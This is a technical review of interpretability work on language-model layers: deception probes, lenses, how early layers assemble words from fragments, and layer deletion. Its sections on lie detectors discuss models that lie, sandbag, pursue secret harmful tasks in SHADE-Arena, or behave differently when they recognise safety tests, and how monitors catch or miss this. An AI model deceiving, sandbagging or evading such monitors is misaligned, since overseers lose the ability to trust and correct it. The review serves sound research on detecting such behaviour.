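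One of Kumar's own checks supports this explanation. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probe treated these like the real lies, scoring 0.999 on the correct answers and 0.998 on the lies in the 4-billion-parameter model. Kumar points out that this could reflect an intention to deceive that the model didn't carry out, but could equally mean that the probe only recognises the kind of prompt.

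The same thing seems to happen in Llama 3.3 70B. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt eight earlier probes, including one that its inventors had used on models with hidden triggers. Their rule was to use the earliest layer with the highest score on held-out training data, which was a middle layer for most probes. For two of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill's study, the rule would have picked layers 4 and 5, but they overrode it and used layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate set of role-play lies.

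They had good reason to do so, since a high score at layer 4 is poor evidence of a lie detector when the data contain the word "honest" or "dishonest". Kumar took a similar precaution and excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. But later layers can also contain the cue, because the residual stream can carry a trace of the instruction all the way to the output. The layer Kumar chose in the 4-billion-parameter model was the last of its 34.

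So early-layer probes are useful as a control. If a probe for an abstract concept like deception already works almost perfectly at layer 4, the training data probably contain a shortcut, and a researcher who trained probes only on layer 40 would have no such warning. Researchers can run this control with activations from the early layers, without having to explain those layers' weights.

### What happens on new data

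A probe can also do well on the kind of data it was trained on and fail on other kinds. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, but 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on the new datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950 at the same layer, so the information was present there, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

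Von Klinski and colleagues looked for the shortcuts that produce such failures. They had three models answer questions in character, for example as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In Llama 3.3 70B, the honest-or-dishonest instruction probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.862. But the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt, while the false ones followed a persona prompt. When both followed the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

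In another test, Von Klinski and colleagues asked "What is 7+6?" and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception had given reversed results on some of the other tests. The probes seemed to be tracking obedience. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the personas under a shared prompt.

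Kumar similarly found that asking the 27-billion-parameter model to write in styles such as a pirate's or a poet's reduced its probe to chance. Training on four of the styles restored the average score to 0.983 on four others. But when Kumar tested why probes fail to transfer between kinds of deception, moving to the layer that suited the new data slightly lowered the average score. Better training data may not fix every gap either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes which generalise well across several kinds of truth score only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

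The choice of layer does matter for one kind of lie. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models, includes replies in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, scores 0.12 on these replies. A probe trained in the same way on the middle layer ranks them well, but it catches none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

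Even the good ranking may be weak evidence of lie detection. Of the 139 lies from Llama, 125 are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which read "I do not know the answer." To find a "knowledge direction," they gave the model 60 easy questions and 60 that nobody could answer, wrote the same denials after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activation vectors. This direction separated the lies from the identical honest replies in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third.

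The largest study so far, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It assembled 163,016 transcripts covering 28 kinds of material and trained several types of probe on them. It then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where AI agents carry out an ordinary task and sometimes also a secret harmful one. The best probe detected the secret task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. A probe also separated two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely.

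All of these probes read six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The result is the best evidence that a deception monitor can work without reading early layers. The failures elsewhere are only weak evidence against this conclusion, because most of the improvements came from better training data and none required explaining early-layer weights.

### Whether layer choice follows evidence or habit

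Most of these studies read the middle layers, but not all of them checked the alternative.

| Study | Did it try early layers? | Layers used, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way up |
| Kumar | Yes | The best layer above the first 30%, to avoid cues from the system prompt |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Yes | The earliest layer with the top validation score, except for two probes |
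| Yoo and Skapars | No | Layer 15 of 32, which had transferred best in an earlier analysis |
| Al Zami and colleagues | No | Mainly the middle layer, following earlier work; their sweep began at layer 20 of 80 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | No | Six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the depth |

Researchers first chose the middle layers based on evidence. The rule that von Klinski and colleagues used favours early layers, because it takes the earliest when several are equally good, and it still selected a middle layer for most probes. Boxo's curves show the same pattern. Later researchers adopted the middle layers as a default and worked on other questions. That is a reasonable way to build a detector, but because they never trained a probe on the early layers, their success isn't further evidence that those layers lack a concept of deception.

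The evidence for any particular depth is also thin. Kumar's intervals for the best layer cover most of each model's layers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, a sweep picks layer 47 of the 64 in Qwen3 32B, which is already a late layer. Most tests of the early layers have used datasets with obvious shortcuts. A fairer test would train probes at every layer on data like those of von Klinski and colleagues, in which neither obedience nor the system prompt reveals the answer.

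### Jealousy across eight models

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) studies jealousy in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and goes further than most of the deception work in comparing layers. Shou and Guan wrote 200 pairs of short stories for jealousy and another 200 for each of two causes, the other person's superiority and how much the narrator cares about the activity. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. Shou and Guan then prompted the model to judge the level of advantage and recorded the vector at the last token before the answer.

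They subtracted the average vector of the "low" stories from that of the "high" ones and checked whether the resulting direction ranked new pairs correctly. Accuracy fluctuated widely in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers, and then settled near 100%. As a control, they varied whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which shouldn't affect jealousy.

Some of the probes scored well in very early layers. Shou and Guan found that these probes performed poorly on later layers and concluded that the early successes might come from superficial features, such as sentence length. That is quite possible, but the test can't establish it, because a model may represent the same information along one direction in layer 3 and another in layer 20. A probe trained on layer 3 would then fail on layer 20 even if it had found the right concept. Testing the early probes at their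 own layers, on stories with different wording and length, would be more informative.

Shou and Guan also added a multiple of each cause's direction to the residual stream, one layer at a time, and measured how the models' jealousy ratings changed. The effects were erratic in early layers. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, they became consistent from layer 23 of 48 onwards, and the weekday direction had little effect. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide, that the directions in later layers influence the model's answer.

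It is weaker evidence about the early layers. Shou and Guan added a direction at the same strength at every layer of a given model. Residual-stream vectors usually grow as layers add to them, so the same addition is proportionally larger in early layers and may just disrupt the computation. The direction they added in the early layers also came from layers where their method had worked badly.

### Reading layers as words

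Probes require researchers to choose a concept in advance. Another approach translates a vector into words from the model's vocabulary, using the matrix that normally produces the final prediction. The original version, the logit lens, applies that matrix directly to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a refinement called the tuned lens, which first passes the vector through a linear map trained to match the model's final prediction.

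Gupta and colleagues gave four models passages from Wikipedia and recorded the top-ranked next token after each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and "of", made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of those common early guesses had changed by the final layer. They explain that a model with little context does best by guessing common words, and that later layers refine the guess.

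The tuned lens shows only what a vector reveals about the next token, so the early layers may contain more than word frequencies. The vector at "Jordan" might contain the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball even when the likely next word is "was". In the athlete study, a classifier could usually identify the sport by layer 6 of a smaller Pythia model with the same number of layers. That result fits poorly with Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that early layers can't yet access stored facts because these lie in the middle MLPs.

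At Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues built a lens for a broader question, namely which words a vector disposes the model to say at any later point. They describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the vector there affects the final-layer vectors at the same token and later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ (the Jacobian), and read a vector h as

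lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W is the model's final matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. Averaging is meant to isolate a general readiness to talk about something from its role in one particular sentence.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", although neither was in the prompt or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". It also showed words such as "fake" when a model seemed to recognise a safety test, and removing those representations could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. The removal result gives supporters of the location premise causal evidence as well as a correlation.

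Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The readouts become coherent after that, and in the last few layers they show the word the model is about to produce. The noisy third includes all of the early layers and some of the middle ones.

The implications for early layers depend on how well the lens works there. It replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map, so it has far more layers to replace at layer 3 than at layer 60. It also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues note that it recovers meaningful content from layers where the logit lens gives gibberish, so the first readable layer depends partly on the tool. They also found that the model could still speak fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences after they suppressed this verbalizable content.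 This suggests that, at any depth, the lens misses a good deal of the model's computation.

### Where a concept is readable and where the model computes it

A probe curve peaks where information is easiest to read, which isn't necessarily where the model computes it. Suppose an early layer separates lies from honest answers by 1 unit along some direction, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in both groups. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the separation in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.76. If middle layers amplify the difference to 4 units while the variation stays the same, the AUROC rises to 0.998. The curve would then peak in the middle even though those layers had only amplified an existing difference. The baseball neuron in the athlete study partly works this way, by amplifying a signal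 from earlier layers.

A probe's results also depend on which token it reads. Boxo, Kumar, and Shou and Guan all read the last token of a prompt or response. In "The capital of Mozambique is", a probe for the continent at "is" would probably fail in the first layers and succeed later, though the model might have identified the country at "ique" many layers earlier. The accuracy curve at "is" would then show when attention moved the information there, and a researcher would have to probe earlier tokens to find when the model first represented it.

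An experiment by Gupta and colleagues illustrates this. While a model judged the sentiment of a sentence, they copied its vector at the answer position into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". So the early vector at the answer position hardly matters, presumably because later layers can still get the necessary information from the question through attention. That doesn't make the early layers dispensable at the question's own tokens, where the model has to interpret the text.

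Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, came closer to locating a computation. They trained probes only on what each layer adds to the residual stream. The probes had to recognise patterns such as ABBA across sequences with no words in common, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They worked best on the middle layers' additions. In a separate experiment, removing attention heads that a statistical score identified as combining information reduced reasoning accuracy more than removing random heads.

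This is good evidence that middle layers do something important for abstract patterns. But a pattern may still originate earlier, since a layer's addition includes whatever its attention heads copy from other tokens, and an earlier layer may have computed the pattern at those tokens. To test this for deception, researchers could copy early-layer activations from an honest run into a deceptive one, one token at a time, and check whether a middle-layer probe's score changes. Yoo and Skapars say they haven't tested whether the directions they found have any causal role, so even the causal role of middle layers is often an open question.

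Someone who only wants to detect lies may not need to know where they begin, unless the probe detects none. Most of these studies define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Mozambique, but the early layers represent the country as Martinique and the model answers "Fort-de-France". The answer, though wrong, is honest by that definition, and a perfect deception probe should give it a low score. A low deception score therefore doesn't show that the model has read its input correctly.

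## How early layers assemble words from fragments

A probe on the middle layers is limited by how well the model has processed its input. Much of that processing is detokenization, which combines several tokens into one representation of a word or name. Researchers understand detokenization better than anything else the early layers do, so it is a fair test of the claim that these layers are solved. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Elhage and colleagues (2022), who found early-layer neurons that fire on the last token of split words and famous names, and to Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), who found neurons in Pythia models that respond to combinations such as "apple developer".

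### Splitting whole words on purpose

Detokenization is hard to study because there is usually no correct vector to compare the model's result with. Nobody knows, for example, what the vector for "Mozambique" should look like after a model joins its three fragments. Busigin and Pinter avoided this problem by using words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. "Poor" is a single token in Llama 2 7B, but a researcher can also feed the model "po" followed by "or". If the model joins the two pieces properly, the vector at "or" should be close to the one it computes for the whole token.

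They call this closeness canonicity:

canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole).

Here h_split is the residual-stream vector at the last fragment and h_whole is the vector at the intact word, both taken after layer 30 of the model's 32. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Busigin and Pinter skip the last layer because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

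To check whether this geometric score was related to the model's behaviour, they split thousands of words in two and compared the model's predictions after the split word with its predictions after the intact one. The most likely next token was the same 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

The low scores reflect a consistent error, in which the model apparently treats the final fragment as the start of a new word. After "ad|vanced" (the bar marks the split), the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after the intact word. After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". The intact word "median" leads to "household" and "income", but after "media|n" the top prediction is "ation", as in "nation".

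This resembles the troublesome kind of early error, in which later layers build sensibly on a wrong reading. Canonicity is measured almost at the output, so in these cases nearly thirty later layers have not corrected the mistake.

### Tracing "po|or" and "err|or"

The words "poor" and "error" can both be split so that they end in the fragment "or". Llama 2 7B handles "po|or" well, with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err|or" badly, with 0.48. The embedding of "or" is the same in both cases, so any later difference at that position must come from attention to the first fragment.

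Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "po|or", saved the output of one component at "or", and put it in place of the same component's output during a run on "err|or". They then let the second run finish and measured how closely its vector at layer 30 resembled the intact word "poor". The result is a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed).

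All three terms are similarities to "poor". Over 6,409 pairs built this way, the similarity averaged about 0.43 in the failed runs and about 0.95 in the successful ones. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of that gap, raising the similarity to roughly 0.7. No other single component at any layer closed as much of the gap, and patching anything in layer 0 had no effect.

Attention in layer 1 also moves information between ordinary words, so a control experiment repeated the test with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, about an eighth of the 50.8% it closed for split words on the same measure.

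Three of the layer's attention heads accounted for most of this effect. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 closed 7% as a pair, but all three together closed 39%, well above the sum of 24%. Their output at "or" is not yet the word itself, since it points only very slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads.

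To find out what the MLP does, Busigin and Pinter reversed the design and used 6,254 pairs that share the first fragment, such as "fo|lder" (canonicity 0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). With these pairs, attention brings nearly the same information to the last position in both runs, and patching it closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. They conclude that attention delivers a signal about the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the fragment already at the last position.

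The patches also changed the model's predictions. In the pairs with a shared last fragment, the patched run matched the intact word's top prediction 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. The rate was 3.9% with a patch from an unrelated word and 60.4% with a successful split.

This is good causal evidence about where the information travels. The patch makes the "err|or" run behave as if the input had been "poor", but it doesn't repair "error" or explain why the model can assemble "poor" and not "error". The MLP result is also ambiguous. The second fragments differ in those pairs, so the patched output might contain the assembled word "folder", or mostly information about "lder" that later layers then combine with "fo". Busigin and Pinter allow for both when they describe what a patch can show. Removing the MLP output of layer 1 lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing that of layer 0 lowers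 it by about as much, so more than one MLP contributes.

### Longer words and other models

When a word has more than two fragments, the intermediate positions pass information along to the last one. Busigin and Pinter took words that the model had assembled correctly and replaced the vectors at all the intermediate fragments with those from a failed run. Canonicity at the last fragment fell by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. Disturbing all the intermediate positions at once does more harm than the sum of disturbing each one separately, so their roles overlap. In Llama 2 7B, the last position has most of the information needed to assemble the word by layer 2 for two-fragment words and by layer 6 for six-fragment words.

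They repeated the measurements on eleven other models and found the same division of labour between attention and MLPs. The depth depended on how each model encodes token order. Rotary encoding (RoPE) builds the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation. ALiBi lowers attention scores by an amount that grows with distance. The older learned-absolute scheme adds a separate vector for each position to the embeddings, and the model must compute distances from those vectors. The table gives the first layer after which copying the last position's vector closes at least 80% of the gap.

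| Encoding of token order | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | layers 1–3 | layers 2–5 | layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | layer 5 | layer 10 | layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | layers 5–10 | layers 8–14 | layers 11–17 |

Of the twelve models, only Llama 2 7B finishes assembling a four-token word within the first 20% of its layers, although GPT-J misses that cutoff by less than a layer. BLOOM, the ALiBi model, needs 18 of its 30 layers. A researcher who skips the first 20% of layers in a model like BLOOM and assumes that the words are already assembled would be wrong about many of the longer ones.

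The sample has only twelve models, and several come from the same family. But the most telling comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which share a tokenizer and a training corpus. GPT-J uses rotary encoding and reaches the threshold for two-token words at layer 1, while GPT-Neo uses learned positions and reaches it at layer 5. They also differ in size, but size doesn't separate the two groups elsewhere in the sample.

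Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token in one step, whereas a model with learned positions first has to recover that distance. They say they haven't tested this. An earlier analysis makes it look incomplete. Kamoda and colleagues, in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first-layer attention weights of GPT-2, which uses learned positions. They split the score that a head gives to an earlier token j from the current token i into six terms. One of them depends only on which two tokens they are:

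(e_i W e_jᵀ) / (σ_i σ_j),

where e_i and e_j are the two embeddings, W combines the head's query and key weights, and the σ's come from layer normalization.

For the fragment "iens", this term in head 7 is largest for " sap" out of all 50,257 vocabulary tokens, and second largest for "Al", giving "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the high-scoring tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Averaged over many fragments, the head's scores rank common token pairs above rare ones with an AUROC of 0.88. Two further terms depend only on position, and together they give nearby tokens higher scores. So the first layer of GPT-2 already has heads that tend to attend to nearby tokens that commonly pair with the current one.

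Yet in the larger versions of GPT-2 that Busigin and Pinter tested, copying the vector after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. If Kamoda and colleagues' result carries over to those sizes, finding the neighbouring fragment can't fully explain the delay. Perhaps the preference for near tokens is too imprecise to separate the last token from the one before it, or perhaps the delay comes from what the model does with the fragments after finding them.

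### Composing a word or looking it up

Researchers dispute what the MLPs do with the fragments. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, argue that models hold an inner lexicon, a stock of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. On their account, attention gathers the fragments at the last position and the MLPs then retrieve the word. If they are right, the early layers might be the extended embedding table that supporters of the black-box premise have in mind.

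The first evidence is that Llama 2 7B represents words and non-words differently. The researchers took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made non-words by shuffling the fragments, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier applied to the last token's vector was near chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the classifier wasn't just detecting fragments that tend to occur together.

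They also tested words that really do take several tokens. They put the last token's vector into a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice", in place of the word to be repeated. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as an input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

For the retrieval step, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs that, when translated into vocabulary, matched the intact word. When they deleted those outputs, which come from about 5% of the layers, the share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number at random had almost no effect. This test is partly circular because they used the same translation method to choose which outputs to delete and to measure the damage.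 In a second experiment that avoids this problem, they split the names of countries and asked for the capitals. Accuracy was 88% with nothing deleted, 74% after random deletions and 41% after deleting the outputs that matched the country's name.

Busigin and Pinter think the MLP composes the word by a continuous transformation. When they multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by a factor α, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They say the lack of a threshold or step rules out discrete retrieval of a stored entry.

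The smooth curve doesn't favour composition, however, because a lookup table would also produce one. Suppose that an MLP retrieves a stored vector v for the word and adds it to an orthogonal residual vector x of the same length. If v is scaled by α, the cosine between x + αv and v is α/√(1 + α²), which is 0 at α = 0, 0.45 at 0.5, 0.71 at 1 and 0.89 at 2. The curve is smooth even though the retrieval was all or nothing, because α scales the vector after the MLP has retrieved it. A better test would scale the signal going into the MLP and check whether the output changes gradually or switches from one word to another.

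The two sides also disagree less than the word "retrieval" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. When they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the model's vector still matched the correctly spelled word in at least one layer for 66% of words. This suggests something more flexible than a list, which would be unlikely to contain every typo.

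The studies also disagree about depth in the same model. Kaplan and colleagues could usually decode a word only after several layers, while Busigin and Pinter located the critical processing in layers 0 to 3 and found that removing any one later MLP had little effect. Much of this disagreement comes from what they measured. Busigin and Pinter's patch succeeds as soon as the vector contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish assembling the word, whereas Kaplan's repetition test needs a vector that already works as a word. This difference doesn't explain Kaplan's drop from 74% to 41% on capitals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that later MLPs are dispensable.

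Feucht and colleagues studied the inner lexicon by looking for information the model loses. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify nearby tokens from a residual-stream vector. At most positions, the current and previous tokens stay fairly easy to recover. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a split word, both the current token and the earlier fragments become hard to recover within the early layers. The other tokens of a name don't show this effect.

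An early mistake may be hard to catch by watching later layers. The embeddings are still part of the sum in the residual stream, but a linear probe at the end of a name can no longer read the spelling, which may survive in a form that the probe can't use. A monitor checking the model's reading against the text would do better to look at the earlier fragments or the text itself.

Feucht and colleagues then used this loss to try to list the lexicon. They scored every sequence of tokens in 500 Wikipedia articles by how much information about its fragments is lost between layers 1 and 9, with a penalty if information about tokens outside the sequence is lost too. The method recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were split words or names. It found fewer than 2% of the articles' split words in that model and about 0.1% in Llama 3 8B. If early layers do contain an extended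 embedding table, researchers can't yet list its entries.

Kaplan and colleagues took the vectors of words that Llama 2 7B had assembled from fragments, mapped them back to the model's input and output tables, and added them as new vocabulary entries, training only two small correction matrices. This shortened the text the model has to process by 10.5% to 14.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. It is a practical success for the black-box approach, because they needed to know at which layer a word becomes readable but not how the weights assemble it.

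### Predicting which splits will fail

Busigin and Pinter also tested whether failures can be detected early. They ranked split words by canonicity, kept the top and bottom fifths, and averaged each group's residual-stream vectors after layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and they scored each new split by how far its vector lies along it. The scores separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own, and 0.97 when they placed the split words in Wikipedia sentences and built the direction from those.

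The direction learned on isolated words still scored 0.91 on new words inside sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. With shuffled labels, the predictor performed at chance.

These figures cover only clear cases, because the test drops the middle 60% of words and with them all the borderline splits, which a working alarm would also have to classify. The test also uses natural sentences but artificially splits words that the tokenizer would have kept whole, so it doesn't establish how well the predictor would do on the names and technical terms that tokenizers do break up.

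It is less clear that anyone needed to understand the mechanism to build the predictor. Busigin and Pinter chose to read layer 2 because of the patching experiments, but a researcher could have found a suitable layer by trying them all. Predictors trained on sentences also stay accurate in later layers, so someone with labelled examples to train on could detect a failure to assemble a word without reading the early layers. The direction learned on isolated words does work less well in deeper layers, with its score falling below 0.7 in some models as context accumulates at the last fragment. Reading an early layer gives a warning before the rest of the model has run, which saves computation, and the warning depends less on the surrounding text.

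### How local the early layers are

All of this concerns tokens that belong to a longer word, but the preprocessing premise is that early layers deal only with nearby text for every token. Nanda and colleagues tested a version of this premise alongside their work on athletes. They recorded the residual stream at a token in passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, then recorded it again after cutting all but the last five or ten tokens. If early layers ignore distant text, the two vectors should be nearly identical in those layers and diverge in later ones.

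They compared the vectors by cosine similarity after subtracting the average vector over all tokens, because residual-stream vectors share a large component that would make any two look alike. The squared cosine is a rough measure of how much two vectors overlap, so a cosine of 0.9 means an overlap of about 81%.

Similarity was clearly higher in early layers, but still below 1. It declined gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10 and then levelled off, and even ten tokens of context usually left a noticeable difference. Cutting the text to the current token alone lowered similarity far more, even right after layer 0. This means early layers take in neighbouring words immediately, so the high similarity with five tokens doesn't just reflect how little those layers change. The team called the result a soft specialization.

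The effect varied by kind of token, which the averages don't show. After layer 0, the missing text barely affected word fragments and less common words. It affected punctuation most, and common words such as "of" and "they" noticeably. The team guessed that punctuation and common words can start collecting information from further back because they don't need to be assembled. For example, commas may summarise the sentiment of a whole clause. Full stops and newlines may also differ because models sometimes direct spare attention to an early one, and shortening the text can make an ordinary full stop take on this role.

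A reader objected in the comments that the plot shows no specialization by distance. The curves for five and ten tokens fall together, and the ten-token curve drops most in the early layers, which suggests that text from more than ten tokens back enters mostly there. The reply was that five and ten tokens are both short range, and that the claim was that early layers pay less attention to text a hundred tokens back. The reader then asked why the plot didn't include longer cutoffs.

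The reader has the stronger argument. The experiment shows that near text matters more than distant text at every depth. To show that distant text comes in later, the ten-token curve would have to stay near 1 through the early layers and then fall, but it starts falling immediately. Cutoffs of 50 and 100 tokens might still support the weaker claim, as might the reader's proposal to measure directly how far back each attention head attends.

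Layer 0 has at least one clear exception. The team mention that GPT-2 Small has a head there that detects repeated tokens, which requires looking beyond nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of the weights provides similar evidence. Head 1 of GPT-2's first layer gives its highest token scores to copies of the current token, and these scores vary more than those that depend on position. Such a head should be able to find a repeated name well outside the current phrase.

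### How far detokenization is solved

"Fragments go in, words come out" describes the inputs and outputs of early layers well for common English words, and the exceptions often do little harm to performance. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) gave instruction-tuned models text with randomly chosen token splits on 20 benchmarks, and the models kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance. Even with every character as a separate token, they kept up to 90.8%. A model that has trouble with "advance|d" in isolation can presumably recover much of the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

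Models without that later training did much worse. Zheng and colleagues found that these models understood the text but treated the odd splits as misspellings, imitated them, and then produced nonsense. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compared standard, random and character-level splits of the same strings and found that robustness also varies by language. The studies of mechanism offer little evidence about this variation, since Busigin and Pinter worked only with English, as did Feucht and colleagues.

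Researchers have located the components fairly well in one model, Llama 2 7B, down to three heads and a handful of MLPs. In the other eleven models, they know the layers but not the heads. They have explained only half of the process from the weights, and in a different model, GPT-2. Kamoda and colleagues can show why "iens" attends to "sap", but nobody has shown how an MLP turns the two into "sapiens", or why the model can assemble "po|or" but not "err|or". Researchers can predict failures better than they can explain them, at least in clear-cut cases.

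The patching results, the failure predictor and Kaplan's deletion experiments all come from words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. Busigin and Pinter had to use such words because measuring canonicity requires a single token for comparison. A model is unlikely to learn "po|or" during training, because its tokenizer always produces "poor". But "Moz|amb|ique" may have appeared thousands of times in the training data, and the model may well store that combination even if it has to compose "poor" from its fragments. The debate over composition and retrieval could therefore have a different answer for each kind of split. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method can't test rare words, technical terms and names, where a failure would probably matter most. Kaplan's repetition test doesn't need a single-token version of the word, so it could provide the measure of success that patching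 experiments on real names lack.

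## What breaks when early layers are removed

The patching experiments on "po|or" identify one job of the early layers, but they don't measure how much the rest of the model depends on those layers. A blunter method is to remove a whole layer and measure how much worse the model performs. Engineers remove layers to make models cheaper to run, and interpretability researchers do it to learn what each layer contributes. Removing the first layer usually does enormous damage. Whether that is a reason to study the layer closely depends on why the damage occurs.

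### Deleting one layer or swapping two

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, later revised), Lad, Lee, Gurnee and Tegmark applied two interventions to every layer of eight models, four from the GPT-2 family and four from Pythia. In a deletion, they left out everything that layer k would have added to the residual stream (aₖ + mₖ in the earlier sum), so layer k + 1 received the same vector as layer k. In a swap, they kept all the weights but ran layer k + 1 before layer k.

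They ran the models on a million tokens of text and compared the predictions with those of the intact model. One measure was the share of positions at which both models ranked the same token first. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities. If p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the two models give to token t, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

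where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the altered model gives it 0.6. If we lump all other tokens together, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. Both models still rank the same token first, so the first measure would miss this change.

Deleting or swapping layers in the middle of the models did little harm. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The altered models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

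In the middle layers, swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting a layer, so some neighbours may work in either order. In two of the models, Lad and colleagues also found that when they moved an MLP from the first half of the model one place earlier, its output was closer to that of the layer it displaced than to its own usual output. Such a layer's output therefore depends a good deal on the vector it receives.

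### Four proposed stages of inference

To explain why the ends of a model are fragile and its middle is robust, Lad and colleagues proposed that inference has four stages. They looked for signs of each stage in 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
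| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning improve while next-token guesses stay uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

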